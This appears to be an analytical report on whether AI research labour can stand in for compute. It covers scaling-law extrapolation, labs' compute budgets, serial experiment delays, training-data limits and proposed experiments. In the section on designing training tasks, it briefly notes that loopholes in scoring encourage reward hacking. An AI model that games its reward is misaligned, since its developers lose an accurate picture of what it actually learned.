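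Quarterly headcounts of research staff would make it possible to separate the effect of hiring from that of AI. In the worked example with doubled experiment compute, labour had to triple. If Anthropic also had 1.5 times as many researchers as its old trend implied, AI would have to supply only a factor of 2, and its direct share of the gain would fall from two-thirds to about 42%. This calculation overstates the contribution of hiring because it assumes that having 1.5 times as many researchers is equivalent to having the same researchers work 1.5 times as fast.

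Even with all these series, researchers could divide the credit only if they knew how much labour and compute each contribute. Ho and Whitfill proposed assigning compute budgets at random, which would measure this most directly. A lab might learn nearly as much from its own records by comparing what teams achieved before and after their chip supply changed for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a late delivery or a data centre failure.

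## Large experiments, data and other inputs that reasoning does not replace

Even labs with excellent researchers need compute for experiments, because a small test run can't always show how a change will affect a large model. They also have to wait for some results before they can plan the next run, and they need data that nobody can produce by reasoning alone. Better reasoning can reduce the compute, waiting and data a lab needs, though some of these are much easier to reduce than others.

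### Why small runs can mislead

A language model's error falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Researchers usually describe the pattern with a power law,

error − floor = a × C^(−b),

where C is training compute, the floor is the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants for a given training method. To predict the result of a large run, researchers train a series of small models, fit this curve to their errors and extend it.

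If two methods have the same b, the better one saves the same fraction of compute at every size, so a small run is enough to compare them. If b differs, the saving changes with size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method matches the old one at some amount of compute C₀, and at any other amount C it divides the compute needed by (C/C₀)^0.1. In a run a thousand times smaller than C₀, the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one. In a run a thousand times larger, it needs half as much. A researcher who could only do the small run would probably drop the idea. If the exponent were −0.1 instead, the new method would halve the compute needed in the small run but double it in the large one.

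Several small runs can reveal such a trend before the curves cross, but only if the researcher measures it precisely. For a run a million times larger, an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the prediction by a factor of 2.

A well-known extrapolation from small models turned out to be wrong for larger ones. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how labs should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data, and recommended that data grow more slowly than the model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested, but that Kaplan's is less efficient at larger sizes. At the scale of 2023, it would have taken 3.7 times as much compute as Hoffmann's.

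Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to using small models, leaving some weights out of the parameter count, and warming up the learning rate over the same period at every model size. A careful analyst might have found the last two without larger runs, so better reasoning could prevent some mistakes of this kind.

### How much past progress depended on scale

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given pretraining result about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which algorithms were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had cut compute by a factor of less than 2. Multiplied together, the separate effects came to a 21.7-fold reduction compared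 with an LSTM, the main type of network for language before transformers. When the team measured all the changes at once, the reduction was only 7.9-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

They then trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and compared how fast the error fell. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. They needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Undoing the tested improvements that came after the first transformers hardly changed the slope, which suggests that those improvements help small and large models about equally. Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 gave these savings:

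| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every size | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

In a run about a million times smaller, the total saving might be only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. The total at 2023 scale still falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think this gap could come from better data, smaller innovations or errors in their own curves.

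The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the largest model the team trained, and a small error in the LSTMs' slope would change it a lot. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning. The study stops at 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

The transformer was already clearly better in the small runs, so a researcher with few chips would have seen that it was a good idea but underestimated its value. The study is so far stronger evidence that labs need large training runs to benefit from new algorithms than that they need large experiments to discover them. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms harm small models and help large ones, but they don't identify any.

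Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an extreme case, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays fixed, better algorithms raise capability until A equals T, and after that they add nothing. A lab with brilliant automated researchers and no new chips would soon stop improving. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that labs may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers who expected compute to stay fixed would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small ones, and better reasoning could help them look.

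Reasoning can help a lab design its small runs and notice flaws in an extrapolation, but it can't confirm that a trend continues past the largest run anyone has done. In TasteVal, models saved compute in experiments on a single chip, so the results don't show how well these models would judge ideas for a model thousands of times larger.

### How labs divide their chips

Outsiders know only roughly how compute is divided. To estimate the cost of final training, Denain and Wu take the number of calculations used to train each released model, divide it by the chips' speed, and multiply by a rental price. They guess that the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed for most training and at a lower percentage for reinforcement learning.

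| Company | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

A company behind the leaders should be able to copy what works and spend less on experiments. MiniMax's higher share of development compute spent on final training fits that idea, but much of that share comes from one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%, though this is a low estimate because the total still includes video research. Z.ai doesn't fit the idea either, so even companies that follow others seem to spend most of their development compute on work other than final training.

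Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference (serving users) in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. If final training still took about a tenth of the research half, then roughly 45% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments and other development work, 5% to final training and 50% to inference. The press figures for 2025 imply that Anthropic used about 60% of its compute for research and 40% for inference.

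A lab could run more experiments by using the chips that serve its customers, but it would lose the income that pays for chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If half of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about four dollars of revenue.

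Buying more chips takes time. Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure, but some of that capacity won't start until between 2028 and 2031. Several of its suppliers also compete with it and could put their own needs first. A lab's supply of AI labour can therefore grow much faster over a few months than its supply of chips.

### Research agents and experiments on the same chips

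Research agents use chips that could be running experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the clearest sign of how quickly this use is growing: the share of research compute that goes to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would have taken almost nothing from experiments, while a rise from 0.2% to 20% would have taken a fifth of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any lab spends on inference for research.

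Running agents could take more than half of a lab's chips away from experiments. Suppose that agents did all of the lab's research labour and that the amount they did was proportional to the number of chips they ran on. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research would then go fastest with 55% of the chips running agents and 45% running experiments.

A model that reasons better by writing more adds to this competition for chips. If a model instead reaches the same conclusions with half the compute, the lab gets twice the labour from the same chips, which under these assumptions speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If labour replaces compute less easily than Greenblatt's formula assumes, the lab should use some of the saved chips for experiments.

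### Waiting for one run before planning the next

With enough chips, a lab can run a hundred independent experiments in the time it takes to run one. But when the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last, the lab has to run them one after another.

More chips can replace some of this waiting, but the number needed rises steeply as the wait gets shorter. Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest learning rate at which training stays stable, to within a thousandth of the range where it might lie. Each run shows only whether one value is too high. One run in the middle of the range halves it, and n evenly spaced runs at the same time divide it by n + 1. The table assumes that each run takes 23 hours, as Xin's longest did.

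| Runs at a time | Rounds | Total runs | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 4.8 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 1.9 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 1.0 |

Cutting the wait from ten rounds to five takes 50% more runs, but cutting it from two rounds to one takes more than 16 times as many.

Thinking faster between runs saves little time. If a researcher who works one run at a time needs four hours to read each result and prepare the next run, the search takes 270 hours. An agent that did this work instantly would cut that to 230. Thinking better can save more time by reducing the number of rounds. A researcher who can use knowledge of similar models to narrow the range 32-fold at the start needs five rounds instead of ten, with no extra chips. Someone who can tell from a stable run how close it came to failing may need even fewer.

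These savings are harder to get at the largest scale, where each run takes months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that companies with little compute would need perhaps three months to train their own version of a new model, even if they knew at once how to copy it. A lab that needs the result of one three-month run to design the next can do at most four a year.

Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and, on that trend, would reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a run that starts later can overtake them by using better chips and algorithms. Faster algorithmic progress shortens this limit, so labs whose research speeds up have a reason to train for less time on more chips.

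### Data that a lab has to collect

Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the growth in training compute doesn't explain, so it includes gains from better training data. Epoch AI argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be improvement in data quality. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability is therefore not enough to tell whether researchers found better methods or better data.

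Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks from experience in the field that better data has mattered far more than most changes to the network or the optimiser, including Muon. He finds that few methods have had a massive effect in recent years. The main ones are reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and an extra training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and both depend heavily on their datasets. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of data and model recipes from 2019 to 2025 and also attribute most of the progress to data.

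Some evidence suggests that better data accounts for only a small part of the total gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although the researchers who ran it credited their own new dataset with a factor of 10. Even a factor of 10 is small compared with a total gain in the thousands. But those tests cover only pretraining on web text, and data for later stages may matter more for the skills that researchers use.

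Data has been very important, but it is unclear whether labs can keep improving it. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time gain. Patel and Han warn that pretraining progress will stall if text written by models helps little, though they didn't test such text. Labs do rely on model-written text, but generating it takes inference compute, so part of the data shortage becomes a shortage of chips.

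Later training requires examples of expert work, tasks for reinforcement learning, and feedback from users. AI can help with some of these more than others.

Examples of expert work are slow to collect, and one objection to forecasts of very fast progress is that AI would need millions of them for every job, which could take years or decades to record. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this and other data limits would slow an acceleration but not stop it. AI research is probably easier to collect data for than most jobs, because labs already have the code, logs and results of their own experiments. But they have far fewer examples of good choices between research questions, since a six-month project gives only one.

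Models that write good code can produce many tasks for reinforcement learning. They can also produce worked examples by attempting each problem repeatedly and keeping the solutions that pass. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* reports Greenblatt's view that tasks improved over the past two years mostly because labs learned what to build, while Patel gives more weight to data from human experts. If Greenblatt is right, producing good tasks depends largely on judgement and engineering, and better reasoning should increase the supply.

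The hard part of designing a training task is scoring it. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November tests useful, and good training tasks take much the same skill to design. A lab can accept a lower standard for training tasks than for evaluations, because it can generate thousands and discard the bad ones, but any remaining loopholes encourage reward hacking.

Models can also learn from the output of stronger models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Training on such output helps a company catch up, but the leading lab has no stronger model to learn from.

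Reasoning helps least with feedback from real use. A model can simulate how a user would react, but the simulation is based on what the model already knows. To learn whether people keep an agent's code six months later, a lab has to release the agent and wait.

### A lab that may lose its chips

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has capable agents but may soon lose compute. New US licensing rules could end its access to the Nvidia chips it uses in data centres outside China. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses these chips entirely.

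Moonshot's models are good at coding and did well on the NanoGPT Speedrun, but the company apparently doesn't expect them to make up for the missing chips. If each release took a fixed amount of compute, losing half the supply would double the time between releases. If Moonshot would lose more than half and still expects that time only to double, it must expect better methods or other chips to replace some of the lost compute.

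This is an expectation reported second-hand, and the company has an interest in how people see the rules. It also doesn't separate the limits on experiments, final training and inference, which all use the same chips. Moonshot might have plenty of good ideas but lack the chips to train the next model. Its actual release dates over the next two years will be better evidence, especially if it also publishes how much compute each model took.

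### Experiments that could measure the limits

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that more analysis of historical data will add little, because nobody controlled which data, algorithms or amounts of compute were used together. They propose three kinds of experiment.

- Train models with different combinations of old and new data and old and new algorithms, to separate the two sources of progress. Patel and Han's comparison is a start on this.
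- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, as discussed earlier.
- Take methods that worked in small training runs and test how many still work in large ones.

If most methods that work in small runs also worked in large ones, labs could do much of their research on small models, and compute would limit them less. But testing whether methods still work at frontier scale takes a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill also accept that experiments won't settle the question if the economic model used to interpret them is wrong.

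Randomly assigning compute budgets would also be hard for a lab, because it would have to keep chips from some of its best researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running the experiment with AI agents instead of people or, easier still, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Trials with AI agents can also vary the amount of labour much more than trials with human researchers can. If labour and compute have equal weights, tripling labour on the same chips multiplies research effort by 1.7 when the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and by 1.5 when it is 0.5. Random variation between teams could easily hide that difference. With a hundred times the labour, the multipliers are 10 and 2. No lab could hire a hundred times as many researchers for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many agents on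 a small problem.

Such a trial would measure the value of more labour, which may differ from the value of better reasoning. A lab could measure both by also varying the model or its effort setting. If a stronger model with ten chips found as much as a weaker one with twenty, its better reasoning would have replaced half the experiment compute, at least at that scale.
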